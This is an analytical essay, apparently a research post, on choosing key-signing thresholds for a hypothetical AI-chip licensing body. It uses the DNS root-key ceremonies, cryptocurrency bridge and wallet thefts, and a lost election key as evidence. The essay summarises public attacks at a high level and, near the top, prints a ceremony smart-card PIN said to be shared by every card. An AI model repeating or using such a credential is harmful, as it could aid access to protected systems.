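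|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 0.38% | 0.018% |
| 5-of-7 | 0.0006% | 2.6% |

Routine signing uses the rule that rarely stalls because it has to happen every quarter. A recovery should almost never happen and can usually wait, so it uses the rule that is harder to abuse.

A crypto officer's key opens a deposit box inside the facility, and the smart card that activates the device stays in the box. The policy prints the PIN, which is 11223344 for every card. A thief who stole three officers' keys would still have to enter a guarded building and get into the safes, which two staff members open, so there is little point in robbing or threatening the officers. A licensing body whose members sign from their own offices would be much easier to attack through its keyholders, so the root key's clean record is weak evidence of how such members would fare.

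The officers also have an easier job than a licensing body would. They watch staff follow a script and vouch that nothing improper happened. They don't decide whether a government or company deserves a signature, so we can't tell from their record how often seven people would disagree about a hard request.

### Missed flights and a locked safe

IANA plans for individual absences by inviting a spare officer. Its *Key Ceremony Roles* says that a ceremony needs three officers and that organisers always look for at least four. LACNIC's *DNS root key signing* (2025), written by one of the officers, names four who took part in the April 2025 ceremony.

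If only four of the seven officers are invited to a ceremony, three of those four must attend to meet the 3-of-7 rule. If each officer independently has a 10% chance of missing the ceremony, too few will attend 5.2% of the time. With a 5% chance, this falls to 1.4%. Inviting all seven would cut it from 5.2% to 0.018% in the 10% case, but would add three trips per ceremony, many of them between continents.

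IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists 62 numbered ceremonies by August 2026. At least one took place in every quarter from late 2012 to the spring of 2020, so absences never stopped the signing for a whole quarter in those years. The list includes dates and purposes but not who declined or failed to attend, so it can't give a value of q for one person.

In February 2020, an equipment fault delayed the fortieth root KSK ceremony by about three days. Staff doing routine maintenance in El Segundo found the fault, which blocked access to one of the safes, a day before the ceremony was due (Davies, 2020, *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*). A locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock (The Register, 2020). Davies (2020) reported in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the safe was open and a new lock was being installed.

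Having all seven officers present would have made no difference, because no choice of m or n protects against a fault that keeps every keyholder from the key. IANA had two other protections, a replica facility in Virginia with its own seven officers and existing signatures that lasted until the end of March. For a licensing body that issues weekly licences and keeps none in reserve, a three-day delay could use up almost half the licence period.

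Shared suppliers can cause slower problems. *An Singular Anecdote about the DNS Root Zone Signing Ceremony* (Martinez Cagnazzo, 2024) describes what happened when the maker of the devices that hold the root key discontinued them. There was no adequate way to move a key to another maker's device, so IANA generated a new root key in April 2024 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the change went to plan, although ICANN was looking into reports of some affected systems. Replacing a key that computers all over the world trust took two and a half years, even with everyone cooperating.

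### When nobody could travel

The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April 2020, in the first weeks of the pandemic. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record that three of Culpeper's seven officers were based in the United States and that only two of those three could attend. With international travel collapsing, the other five were effectively out of reach, the fewest absences that can block a 3-of-7 rule.

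If officers missed ceremonies independently 10% of the time, five or more of the seven would be unavailable about once in 5,700 ceremonies, or once in 1,400 years, but this happened within ten years. Missed flights help estimate q and closed borders help estimate the common shock, so a record that doesn't distinguish between them will give the wrong value for both.

ICANN's board approved four options, in order of preference:

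- Hold the ceremony as planned, with at least three officers present.
- Find another date that all three US-based officers could make, with no spare.
- Hold it in El Segundo with a minimum of local staff and without the required officers in the room.
- Stop signing the root zone and ask network operators everywhere to switch off DNSSEC checks.

ICANN took the third option. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four officers sent their deposit-box keys to staff. In LACNIC's *A theatrical plot and a secret key*, one officer recalls putting the key in a FedEx envelope and taking it to the post office during full lockdown. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* adds that the keys went separately to different employees and that only seven people would be in the facility, with the officers taking part remotely.

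When IANA first suggested using officers' credentials in their absence, Myasoedov (2020) replied on a mailing list that it would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. IANA answered critics in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that trust should rest on several overlapping controls and not depend entirely on the volunteers.

IANA was probably right about the root key, since the alternative was to let the signatures run out. But a licensing body should take the objection seriously. One option IANA raised was to drill open the deposit boxes. An organisation that can do that in an emergency can also do it at other times, when it is restrained by cameras, auditors and its reputation. If a licensing body's staff can sign without the keyholders whenever someone declares an emergency, the chance of a wrongful licence includes the chance of a false declaration, however large m is.

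The April ceremony also produced nine months of signatures instead of three. ICANN kept the later ones and released them on the normal schedule. The next ceremony came 294 days later and the one after that 245 days later, so ICANN needed the reserve. A licensing body could store licences in the same way, which would avoid the stockpiling by chip owners that Petrie warns about. However, its keyholders would be approving nine months of computing in advance, without knowing what anyone would use it for.

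### Lost keys, threats, insiders and court orders

Outside the root key, the figures are worse, mainly because hardly anyone counts the people who were at risk.

The most quoted figure for lost keys comes from Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis firm, which estimated in 2017 that between 2.8 and 3.8 million bitcoins, or 17% to 23% of those in existence, were permanently lost. The estimate measures the share of coins lost, and many of those date from years when bitcoins were worth almost nothing and nobody looked after them. It doesn't give the chance that a careful institution loses a key in a given year. DIGIT reported that a society of cryptographers had to cancel an election count after one of three trustees lost a key in 2025, but a rate can't be calculated from a single incident.

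A regular inventory is a simple way to get a good denominator for loss rates. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* describes an annual inventory in which each recovery shareholder typically sends a photograph of the share together with a secret phrase. If more than one share is missing, IANA starts planning to replace the whole set. Recovery requires five of the seven shares, so planning starts one loss before recovery would become impossible. A licensing body that ran the same inventory every quarter and published the results would soon know more about lost keys than it could learn from Chainalysis.

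The best evidence on physical coercion comes from attacks on people who own cryptocurrency. The programmer Jameson Lopp keeps a public list of robberies, kidnappings and other attacks on them, which grew by dozens of cases in 2025. Hundreds of millions of people own some cryptocurrency, so the average owner's yearly risk looks lower than one in a million, but that average is useless for keyholders because attackers pick victims who are known to control a lot of money. Nobody knows how many such people there are. *Investigating Wrench Attacks* (Ordekian and colleagues, 2024) found that victims under-report the crime for fear of a second attack, and that experienced security professionals were not immune.

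The rate of insider misconduct can be estimated from two populations, and the results differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, counted 209 Americans involved in espionage from 1947 to 2015, or about three a year. Around 4.2 million people were cleared for access to US secrets in 2015, so the espionage rate is below one per million per year. The US military's screening programme for people who handle nuclear weapons removed a few percent of its members each year in the later Cold War, for reasons such as drug use and negligence.

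Neither figure measures p. The espionage count includes only people who were caught, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than 20 years before his arrest. The removals include many people who would never have betrayed anything. They are more useful for planning n. If a body of nine removed 4% of its keyholders a year as a precaution, it would lose one about every three years and need a trained replacement ready.

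There appears to be no public count of legal orders that force someone to sign something or hand over a signing key. The counts that technology companies publish are of demands for customers' data, and courts can forbid the recipient of an order to mention it. Individual cases are known, such as in 2013, when an American court ordered the email company Lavabit to surrender its private encryption key. Its owner complied and closed the business.

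For government coercion, where keyholders are based matters more than how many there are, because one government can serve orders on everyone within its reach on the same day. A list of nationalities can mislead on this point. IANA's list of keyholders' citizenship shows two Americans among the seven Culpeper officers of April 2020, but according to ICANN's minutes, three were based in the United States, enough for a quorum. Both facilities are also on American soil. During the pandemic, ICANN talked to the US government about special guidance to keep its access to the building. If access can depend on the government's help, the government could also close a site.

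### How nuclear engineers measure shared failures

Designers of nuclear plants also need to know what fraction of pump and generator failures have a shared cause. They can estimate it because there are many similar machines, plants test them on a schedule and operators have to report failures. The NRC keeps a database of common-cause events at American plants, and several countries pool their data through the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency.

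The method is mostly careful counting. Suppose analysts collect 100 failure events from groups of three pumps. One pump failed in 95 events, two failed together in 3, and all three failed together in 2. The *alpha factors* are the shares of events in which one, two and three pumps failed, here 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

The beta factor in the earlier models is the fraction of pump failures that were shared, not the fraction of events. The 100 events include 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 pump failures, and 12 of these were shared, so beta is 12/107, or about 11%. Only 5% of the events were shared, and using that figure as beta would understate it by more than half.

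Many reports are ambiguous. If dirty fuel stops one generator and inspectors find the same dirt in another that still ran, the analysts must decide whether to count this as a shared failure. They can give it partial weight, for example half a single failure and half a double one. These judgements matter because shared failures are rare. With two triple failures in 100 events, the 95% confidence interval for the last alpha factor, the share of events that are triple failures, runs from about 0.2% to 7%, a thirtyfold range.

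The same arithmetic would work for absences from the root key ceremonies if anyone published how often officers missed one for private reasons. The pandemic kept five officers from the April 2020 ceremony. If there had been 20 private absences since 2010, the shared fraction would be 5/25, or 20%. If there had been only five, it would be 50%. Both are well above the 1% to 10% that Lagos and Ávila give for well-designed equipment, which suggests that a designer shouldn't use the engineering figure for people who have to cross borders.

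### What a clean record can prove

For corruption, coercion and hacking, a licensing body will probably have no failures to count at all. This still says something. If each keyholder has a yearly chance r of compromise, the chance of getting through N keyholder-years without one is (1 − r)ᴺ. Set that to 5% and solve for r, and the answer is close to

r = 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this *rule of three* well known among doctors in 1983. Any rate above 3/N would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/N serves as an upper limit.

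The root key's early record is the best documented. ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) states that, after 14 ceremonies, one representative had resigned and none had been removed for a lack of integrity or trustworthiness. IANA's current list doesn't give reasons for later departures, so the second and third rows here assume that nobody has been compromised since.

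| Record without a compromise | N | Upper limit on the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each keyholder, June 2010 to January 2014 | 75 keyholder-years | 4% |
| Each keyholder, June 2010 to December 2026 | 340 keyholder-years | 0.9% |
| An event that compromises a whole quorum, June 2010 to December 2026 | 16.5 years | 18% |

If each of five independent keyholders has the second row's 0.9% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that three or more are compromised in the same year, enough to defeat a 3-of-5 rule, is about one in 150,000. The record is weaker evidence about joint compromise, which the third row covers. Twenty-one people serving for a year provide 21 chances to observe one person being compromised, but only one chance to observe a government or a software flaw compromising several of them at once. The record is therefore consistent with a joint compromise rate as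 high as roughly one in six per year. The true rate is surely far lower, but the reasons for thinking so come from the guards, safes and auditors, not from the count.

The limit also assumes that somebody would notice a compromise. If only one in ten were noticed, the effective N would be a tenth as large, and the limit for each keyholder would rise from 0.9% to 9%. A missing key is noticed at the next inventory, but an officer who has secretly agreed to help a foreign service can go unnoticed until they act.

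Waiting for more data won't solve this, because showing that the yearly rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 keyholder-years, or about 333 years for a body of nine. Pooling records with other institutions is quicker, but it only helps if their keyholders face similar temptations and threats.

### Asking experts

When there are too few records, risk analysts often use *structured expert elicitation*, a set procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements as probabilities. The best-known version is the classical model of the mathematician Roger Cooke. For each uncertain quantity, every expert gives three numbers, which they judge the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The experts also answer test questions in the same form, to which only the organisers know the answers. The organisers then weight each expert's judgements by how well that expert did on the test.

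A well-calibrated expert who answers 20 test questions should have about one true answer below the lowest number, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest. The score compares this with what happened. If sᵢ is the observed share in each range and pᵢ the expected share, calculate

D = 2 × 20 × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

The calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would get a D at least this large, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An overconfident expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.0001 and has practically no influence on the result. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well by being vague.

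A licensing body could use this to estimate the correlation between keyholders, which few people can guess directly. It's easier to ask: "If you learned that A had been compromised, how likely would you think it that B had been too?" The answer converts into a correlation:

ρ = (answer − p)/(1 − p)

If p is 5%, an answer of 14.5% means ρ is 0.1. The organisers should then ask how likely C is to be compromised if both A and B have been. With the same p and ρ, the shared-rate model implies 22% and the model with one shock for everyone implies 73%. This extra question is needed because, as the earlier comparison found, data on pairs can't distinguish the two models.

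The test questions are the weak point, because organisers can only ask about things with known answers, such as how many root keyholders left in a decade or how long a safe repair took. That excludes how often intelligence services have turned members of a licensing body. An expert who is well calibrated on staff turnover may be hopeless on espionage, and the scores wouldn't show it. I would still prefer the experts' ranges to a single number from a committee, if only because the ranges show how little the experts agree.

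### Quiet years and targeted years

Every rate from past years reflects the attackers of those years. Once the keyholders control something a government badly wants, that government may spend years and large sums trying to compromise them, and it will target whichever quorum is easiest.

Suppose that each year there is a one in twenty chance that a state targets the five keyholders, and that each keyholder has a 30% chance of compromise in a targeted year and a 0.1% chance in any other. The body has a 44% chance of going 16 years without a targeted year. It would then have an excellent record, and might put its yearly risk of a wrongful licence under 3-of-5 at one in 100 million. The risk in a targeted year is 16%, so the true average is about 0.8% a year.

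The average chance of compromise is 1.6% per keyholder. Putting that average into the independent model still gives only 0.004%, about 200 times too low, because nearly all the danger comes from years when everyone's risk rises at once.

It makes more sense to ask the experts about quiet and targeted years separately, and then to choose m for the targeted year. If each keyholder has a 30% chance of giving way in a targeted year, going from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 only reduces the risk that enough of them give way to approve a licence from 16% to 10%. A 7-of-9 rule reduces that risk to 0.4%, but if keyholders are absent 10% of the time, it also fails to produce a licence in about one window in nineteen. Making keyholders harder for attackers to reach leads to fewer missed licences. If that lowers each keyholder's chance of giving way to 10%, 3-of-5 keeps the risk below 1%.

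## Reports of lost keys and compromised quorums

Many cryptocurrency companies guard their money with m-of-n rules, and some have published accounts of how thieves got past them. These accounts are useful for comparing the number of keyholders a rule required with the number of separate failures that defeated it. None of the five thefts described here took more than two failures.

### Five signatures from one break-in

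The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a *bridge*, which holds coins on one blockchain and issues matching ones on another. Nine computers called validators each had a key, and any five could approve a withdrawal. On 23 March 2022, an attacker used five keys to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million of the dollar-pegged coin USDC, together worth more than half a billion dollars.

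According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. The fifth key belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's community. In November 2021, the Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis, which was struggling with heavy traffic, to sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. *Back to Building*, Ronin's later postmortem, adds that the attacker got into Sky Mavis's systems by deceiving one employee. Once inside, the attacker could use Sky Mavis's four keys and obtain the fifth signature through the old permission.

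With four keys in one company, 5-of-9 just satisfied the bloc rule, with no allowance for another traitor or absence. The forgotten permission enlarged the bloc to five. With nine keyholders, no value of m can stop a bloc of five from approving a licence alone and also stop it from blocking one.

Ronin responded by raising m to eight, although six would have stopped this attacker. At the illustrative 10% absence rate, the chance of a stoppage is 0.09% under 5-of-9, 0.83% under 6-of-9 and 23% under 8-of-9. Ronin had reason to worry about absences, because it had originally chosen five after some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network.

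Taking one key away from Sky Mavis would have been a better fix. The same break-in and permission would then have produced four signatures, one fewer than 5-of-9 requires. The chance of a stoppage from ordinary absence would have stayed at 0.09%.

Ronin instead blamed the small number of validators and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. He and Yu's proof about extra reviewers implies that more validators help against theft only if m rises with them. The new validators must also be outside Sky Mavis's control.

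Nobody at Sky Mavis was monitoring large withdrawals, so the company discovered the theft only six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. It then kept the bridge closed until late June. A licensing body that discovered a wrongful licence might also have to stop signing while it worked out which keys to replace. It should therefore count the likely stoppage as part of the harm from a wrongful licence.

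### Many servers in one man's account

Multichain, another bridge, divided each key among several servers that had to sign together. In a July 2023 statement that Binance reproduced, the company said Chinese police had taken its chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May. His colleagues contacted the servers' operators, who could no longer log in. All the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could use.

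The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* reports that police took CEO Zhaojun's computers, phones and hardware wallets, the small devices that store cryptocurrency keys. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* quotes the team as writing that its funds and server access were "with Zhaojun and the police".

The team first found that it couldn't repair stuck transactions. Blockworks' *Multichain* reports that in July unauthorised withdrawals took more than $130 million and the project shut down. A different m would not have prevented either failure, because whoever controlled the cloud account could reach every share of the key and lock out every operator.

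The server operators may have looked like separate keyholders because each had a login. A licensing body should therefore check who can lock each keyholder out of the signing machine, as well as who can use the key. This case is especially relevant because the trouble began with an arrest, and a government that wanted to control chip licences could also arrest people.

### Signers who saw the wrong request

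Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.46 billion on 21 February 2025. Its wallet required approval from three of six signers, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). The signers all relied on the website of an outside supplier, Safe, to see what they were approving.

Bybit (2025) announced that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's credentials and used Safe's systems to deceive the signers. Its investigators found no break-in at Bybit. One of them, the security firm Sygnia, found that the signers' browsers had loaded altered code from Safe's cloud storage, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

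Bybit's signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that they were instead approving a change that replaced the program enforcing the signature rule with one the attackers controlled. After that, the attackers needed no more signatures. A chip would have the same weakness if the same keyholders approved both licences and firmware updates, because an attacker who disguised an update as a licence would need to deceive only one quorum, and only once.

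Requiring more signers who trusted the same website would probably not have prevented the Bybit theft. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and said afterwards that the real transaction had been hidden from the signers, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* faults the signers for not checking the full details on their hardware wallets. Checking them might have worked, but Rivas and colleagues point out that the details were hard for a person to read and resembled those of a legitimate transaction from January.

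The value of a separate check depends on what happens when somebody objects. Suppose each of six signers independently has a 20% chance of noticing the substitution.

| What happens under a 3-of-6 rule | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| A signer who objects is replaced by another | 98% |
| Three signers see the request, and any of them can halt it | 51% |
| All six see the request, and any of them can halt it | 26% |

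A 6-of-6 rule would also give 26%, but it would let any signer block every transaction permanently. The body can get the same protection by requiring three signatures, showing the request to all six keyholders and letting any of them delay it while the others investigate.

Rivas and colleagues also suggest a simpler wallet that can do only what the company needs, so that signers can read each request. They further suggest automatically checking signed transactions against a fixed policy. Petrie's firmware licence is short enough to show clearly on a separate device. This would at least show a keyholder which device was being licensed, though it wouldn't help them decide whether that device's owner deserves a licence.

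### Signatures collected in advance

Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026. The company said an attacker had rapidly taken over the administrative powers of its Security Council (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*). The council had five signers and required two signatures.

According to the security firm BlockSec, the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two signers to approve malicious transactions in advance, then kept the signed transactions until the attack. The signers or some of their colleagues may also have had malware on their devices. CoinGape's *Drift Hack Update* reports that Drift found several ways contributors could have been exposed to it.

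Solana transactions normally expire soon after someone signs them, but the attacker used a feature that keeps them valid until someone submits them. The attacker could therefore deceive one signer, wait, and then work on another. If signatures lapsed at the end of each week, an attacker would have to deceive a whole quorum in the same week instead of adding new signatures to old ones.

| Rule | Attack succeeds if signatures lapse weekly | Attack succeeds if signatures stay valid |
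|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 17% | 55% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 21% |

Under these assumptions, making signatures expire helps slightly more than requiring a third signer, and doing both helps far more than either alone. Stockpiled licences are a similar problem in Petrie's firmware design but a much smaller one in the off-switch design.

Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* blames the low threshold and the lack of other safeguards, and both criticisms seem fair. A 3-of-5 rule would have forced the attacker to deceive a third council member, who might have raised the alarm. Autheo reports that approvals took effect with no waiting period, so the other three members had no time to object. A licensing body could let ordinary renewals take effect at once but delay changes to the keyholders, the threshold or the signing software by several days.

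### One malicious node and old software

THORChain is a network for exchanging one cryptocurrency for another. Anyone who puts up enough money can run one of its nodes, and each vault's key is split among a group of nodes. On 15 May 2026, about $10.7 million was stolen from one of the five vaults. THORChain traced the theft to a node that had joined two days earlier.

In a later report, THORChain explained that the node's operator had exploited three weaknesses in the software that nodes use to sign together. The operator deliberately caused 864 signing attempts to fail, and each failure revealed a little about the other nodes' shares. The operator eventually pieced together the whole key and could sign alone. These signatures were indistinguishable from those of a real quorum.

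The honest nodes were all running the same outdated code. The maintainers of the original software had fixed two of the weaknesses in 2023 and the third in 2024, but THORChain's modified copy predated those fixes. THORChain's security team had reviewed the weaknesses and concluded that none was dangerous alone. That seems to have been true, and nobody had publicly described how to combine them.

Raising m, even to n, would not have stopped this attack, because one malicious signer could recover every other member's share. zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org*, which introduces a new reference on such mistakes, uses the theft as an example of how a theoretically sound scheme can fail when implemented in software.

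Chip designers have to choose between giving keyholders shares of a single private key and having the chip count separate signatures. Keyholders who hold shares must exchange messages derived from them whenever they sign, and a flaw in the software can leak the shares. Separate signatures look like the safer default for a small licensing body, because keyholders don't need to exchange anything secret and each can use different software. They are less attractive for Petrie's off-switch, where each of a thousand security blocks would have to check several signatures instead of one. With separate signatures, changing keyholders also requires changing the public keys on the chip.

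THORChain is considering a different remedy, in which each vault needs signatures from two keys that use different kinds of cryptography. An attacker would have to break both, but a fault in either would stop payments, so the network would accept more stoppages in return for better protection against theft.

It also plans to monitor which nodes cause signing failures, since one node had caused far more than its share. A licensing body could easily do the same. If one keyholder's equipment keeps failing partway through signing, someone should find out why before trying again.

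The division into five vaults limited the loss. An attacker would have needed another node and a deposit of hundreds of thousands of dollars to take a second vault. A licensing body could likewise assign chips to several panels with separate keys, so that one corrupted panel could license only some of them. Five panels of five would need 25 keyholders, though. If the same people served on several panels, or every panel used the same software, an attacker might still compromise all the panels at once.

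### A lower threshold for stopping

THORChain requires fewer nodes to stop activity than to make most lasting changes. One node can pause trading for about an hour, and each additional node can add another. A node can do this only once in each cycle of about three days, so it can't keep trading paused by itself. Three nodes can order a longer halt, four can overturn it and five can reinstate the halt. Changes to economic settings, such as fees, need two thirds of the nodes.

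THORChain reports that during the theft, 18 to 20 nodes added their pauses together while others voted for a full halt. They stopped the network within about two hours of the community's first alarm. Automatic checks had already stopped some activity, but the money had been stolen by then.

The same arrangement would work better for licences, because a thief can move stolen coins in minutes, whereas someone training a large AI model needs licences for weeks or months. If a keyholder can delay the next renewal soon after a wrongful licence is discovered, the culprits lose most of what they wanted. The delay must be shorter than the term of the licences already in use plus any grace period, or one keyholder could cause the stoppage that the higher blocking threshold is meant to prevent.

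### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an election for its officers and directors in October and November 2025 using Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the votes. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three had to take part, but one of them lost his part of the key.

According to the association's announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), the association had required all three trustees so that no two could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes. Two trustees did their part, but it was technically impossible to obtain the result without the third's share. The association reran the election from 21 November to 20 December, changed the rule to 2-of-3 and promised clearer written procedures for trustees (Turner, *Leading Encryption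 Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*).

The change made lock-outs much less likely but allowed any two trustees to collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. A reader commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) suggested 3-of-5 instead. Suppose each trustee independently has a 5% chance of being willing to collude and a 2% chance of losing the key.

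| Rule | Trustees needed to collude | Chance that enough would collude | Chance of a lock-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 0.013% | 5.9% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.008% |

The 3-of-5 rule is better than 2-of-3 against both lost keys and collusion. It is worse than 3-of-3 against collusion, even though both take three conspirators, because five trustees can form ten different groups of three. An association with thousands of members should have little trouble finding two more trustees, but a licensing body whose keyholders are major governments may find it harder.

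The IACR could at least ask its members to vote again. If one of the three bodies in Buterin's "pause button" lost its key, the others couldn't restart the chips by negotiating with it, because it would be unable to sign. A 3-of-3 licensing rule therefore needs spare keys or a way to replace lost ones.

### When a different m would have helped

The stoppage figures in this table assume, as before, that each keyholder is independently absent 10% of the time. They show how the change in m would affect ordinary availability.

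| Case | Nominal rule | Failures needed in fact | Common cause | Change to m that would have helped | Effect on the chance of a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | 5-of-9 | One break-in | One company could obtain five signatures | Raise to 6 | 0.09% to 0.83% |
| Multichain | Shares on several servers | Loss of one account | One person controlled every server | None | None |
| Bybit | 3-of-6 | One break-in at a supplier | Every signer relied on one website | Probably none | None |
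| Drift | 2-of-5 | Two deceived signers | One attacker could collect signatures over weeks | Raise to 3, perhaps | 0.046% to 0.86% |
| THORChain | Joint signing by a vault's nodes | One malicious node | Every node ran the same flawed code | None | None |
| IACR | 3-of-3 | One lost key | None | Lower to 2 | 27% to 2.8% |

For Ronin and Drift, the higher threshold would have stopped the attack only if the attacker couldn't get one more signature. Drift's attacker had already deceived two people and had weeks to try a third. Ronin's attacker had used every signature that Sky Mavis could reach, so a sixth would have required a new break-in.

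The attacks that make the news are the ones that the threshold failed to stop. An attacker who steals two keys under a 3-of-5 rule gets nothing, so there is no loss to report, and the keyholders may never find out that the keys were stolen. News reports will therefore overrepresent attacks through shared suppliers and underrepresent thefts of single keys, even if single-key thefts are much more common. For this reason, the reports are not good evidence that m rarely matters.

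### Successes that go unreported

Quorums that work attract no attention either. IACR (2022) published the results of an earlier election on the same voting system, in which the trustees kept their keys safe, and this didn't make the news. These cases can't provide a failure rate without a count of similar organisations that had no trouble.

Much of the evidence comes from the organisations that lost the money. They know most about what happened, but they have reasons to emphasise some causes over others. Bybit stressed that its own systems were sound, although its signers had approved a request they couldn't properly read. THORChain emphasised how much skill the attack took more than how long its software had gone without available fixes. Drift had published only an initial statement when BlockSec wrote its analysis, so the account of how the two signers were deceived is less certain than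 the fact that the attacker took over the council's powers.

The five thefts aren't independent evidence of how attackers work. The FBI attributed the Ronin and Bybit thefts to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea, and Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) also attributes the Drift theft to North Korean actors. Deceiving employees and suppliers may be so common in these cases partly because one country's hackers are good at it.

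Those hackers work for a state, but they wanted money, so they needed to succeed only once and could tolerate being discovered an hour later. A government that wanted to train forbidden models would need renewed licences for months, so it would have a strong reason to keep its corrupted keyholders in place and unnoticed. Cryptocurrency transfers also appear on public ledgers, whereas wrongful licences would leave no public record unless the licensing body published every licence it issued.

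A government might also want to stop a rival's chips by blocking their licences, and cryptocurrency thefts offer little evidence about that risk. Under a 6-of-9 rule, four keyholders can block a licence by refusing to sign, but the thieves had no reason to withhold signatures. Raising m in response to thefts like Ronin's could therefore make a licensing body easier to attack in this way, because it would take fewer keyholders to block a licence.

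Thieves who find one cryptocurrency company too difficult to rob can also try another, but if one body licenses most of the world's AI chips, a government that wants those licences has no other target.

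## Custody standards and rules of thumb

People who guard cryptocurrency and other valuable keys have written rules for choosing m and n. They did not have chip licences in mind, but the models can show what each rule would do for a licensing body.

| Rule | What it constrains | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 or 3-of-5 by default | The count | One stolen or lost key |
| Half, a majority or 75% must sign | The count | A corrupt minority |
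| Never n-of-n | The count | One lost key or one refusal |
| Keep spare keyholders | The count | Absence |
| Spread keys over places, suppliers and employers | Who the keyholders are | A common cause |
| Include outsiders | Who the keyholders are | Control by one organisation |
| Hold drills and replace keys promptly | How keyholders work | Unnoticed losses and thefts |
| Use delays, limits and separate powers | What a quorum can do | A quorum that an attacker already controls |

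### What the rules rest on

The sources contain few numbers. Trail of Bits' *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* (2025) cites an estimate that compromised private keys accounted for 43.8% of the cryptocurrency stolen in hacks in 2024. That is a good reason to worry about keys, but it doesn't help in choosing m.

L2BEAT rates the safety of *rollups*, networks that process transactions separately and settle them on the Ethereum blockchain. Many rollups have a *security council*, a group of keyholders who can change the rollup's software. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) reviews five of these councils and reports that social engineering and malware have not yet succeeded against security councils. This can only be true of rollup councils, because an attacker took over Drift's Security Council in April 2026. It is also weak evidence that compromise is rare, because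 even if the five councils had 15 years of service between them, the rule of three would only put the yearly rate of compromise below 20%.

Many of the authors also have something to sell. Trail of Bits ends its article by offering design reviews. The Security Alliance (SEAL) publishes guidance, written partly by people from security firms, that suggests a "security partner" as an outside signer. L2BEAT holds a seat on one of the councils it reviews, according to Optimism's *Security Council Communication Thread* (2025). These interests favour more equipment, audits and outside reviewers, but don't obviously favour a particular m. The advice to hire somebody therefore deserves more suspicion than the advice on thresholds.

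### Two of three, three of five

*Quorum Key Management*, a guide by the security firm Distrust, describes a rule by its "wrench factor" and its "bus factor". The wrench factor is m, the number of keyholders an attacker must threaten with a wrench. The bus factor is n − m, the number who could be hit by a bus and still leave enough to sign. Distrust recommends at least 2-of-3 and lists 3-of-5, 5-of-7 and 2-of-6 as more resilient. However, 2-of-6 is more resilient only against the loss of keyholders. At the illustrative compromise rate of 5%, the chance of a wrongful licence is 3.3% under 2-of-6 and 0.73% under 2-of-3.

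Vault, a widely used program for storing secrets, splits its master key into five shares and requires three by default, according to KodeKloud's *Unsealing with Key Shards*. *How many PED keys do I need*, from Thales, which makes key-storage devices, shows how someone might arrive at 3-of-5. An organisation that requires three people to be present could add two more keyholders to allow for illness, holidays and business travel.

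| Rule | Spare keyholders | Chance of a wrongful licence | Chance of a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 0 | 0.013% | 27% |
| 3-of-4 | 1 | 0.048% | 5.2% |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 3-of-6 | 3 | 0.22% | 0.13% |

Two spares are reasonable at a 10% absence rate. If keyholders are absent only 2% of the time, one spare already reduces the chance of a stoppage to 0.23%.

The CryptoCurrency Security Standard, published by the industry body C4, requires at least one redundant key from its second level upwards and mentions 2-of-3 as a common way to provide it. It does not otherwise specify m or n. One spare key protects a small group much better than a large one. The chance of a stoppage is 2.8% under 2-of-3, 8.1% under 4-of-5 and 23% under 8-of-9. A stoppage may not matter to a company that can wait a day to move its money, but it would matter to a body that renews licences every week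 and holds none in reserve.

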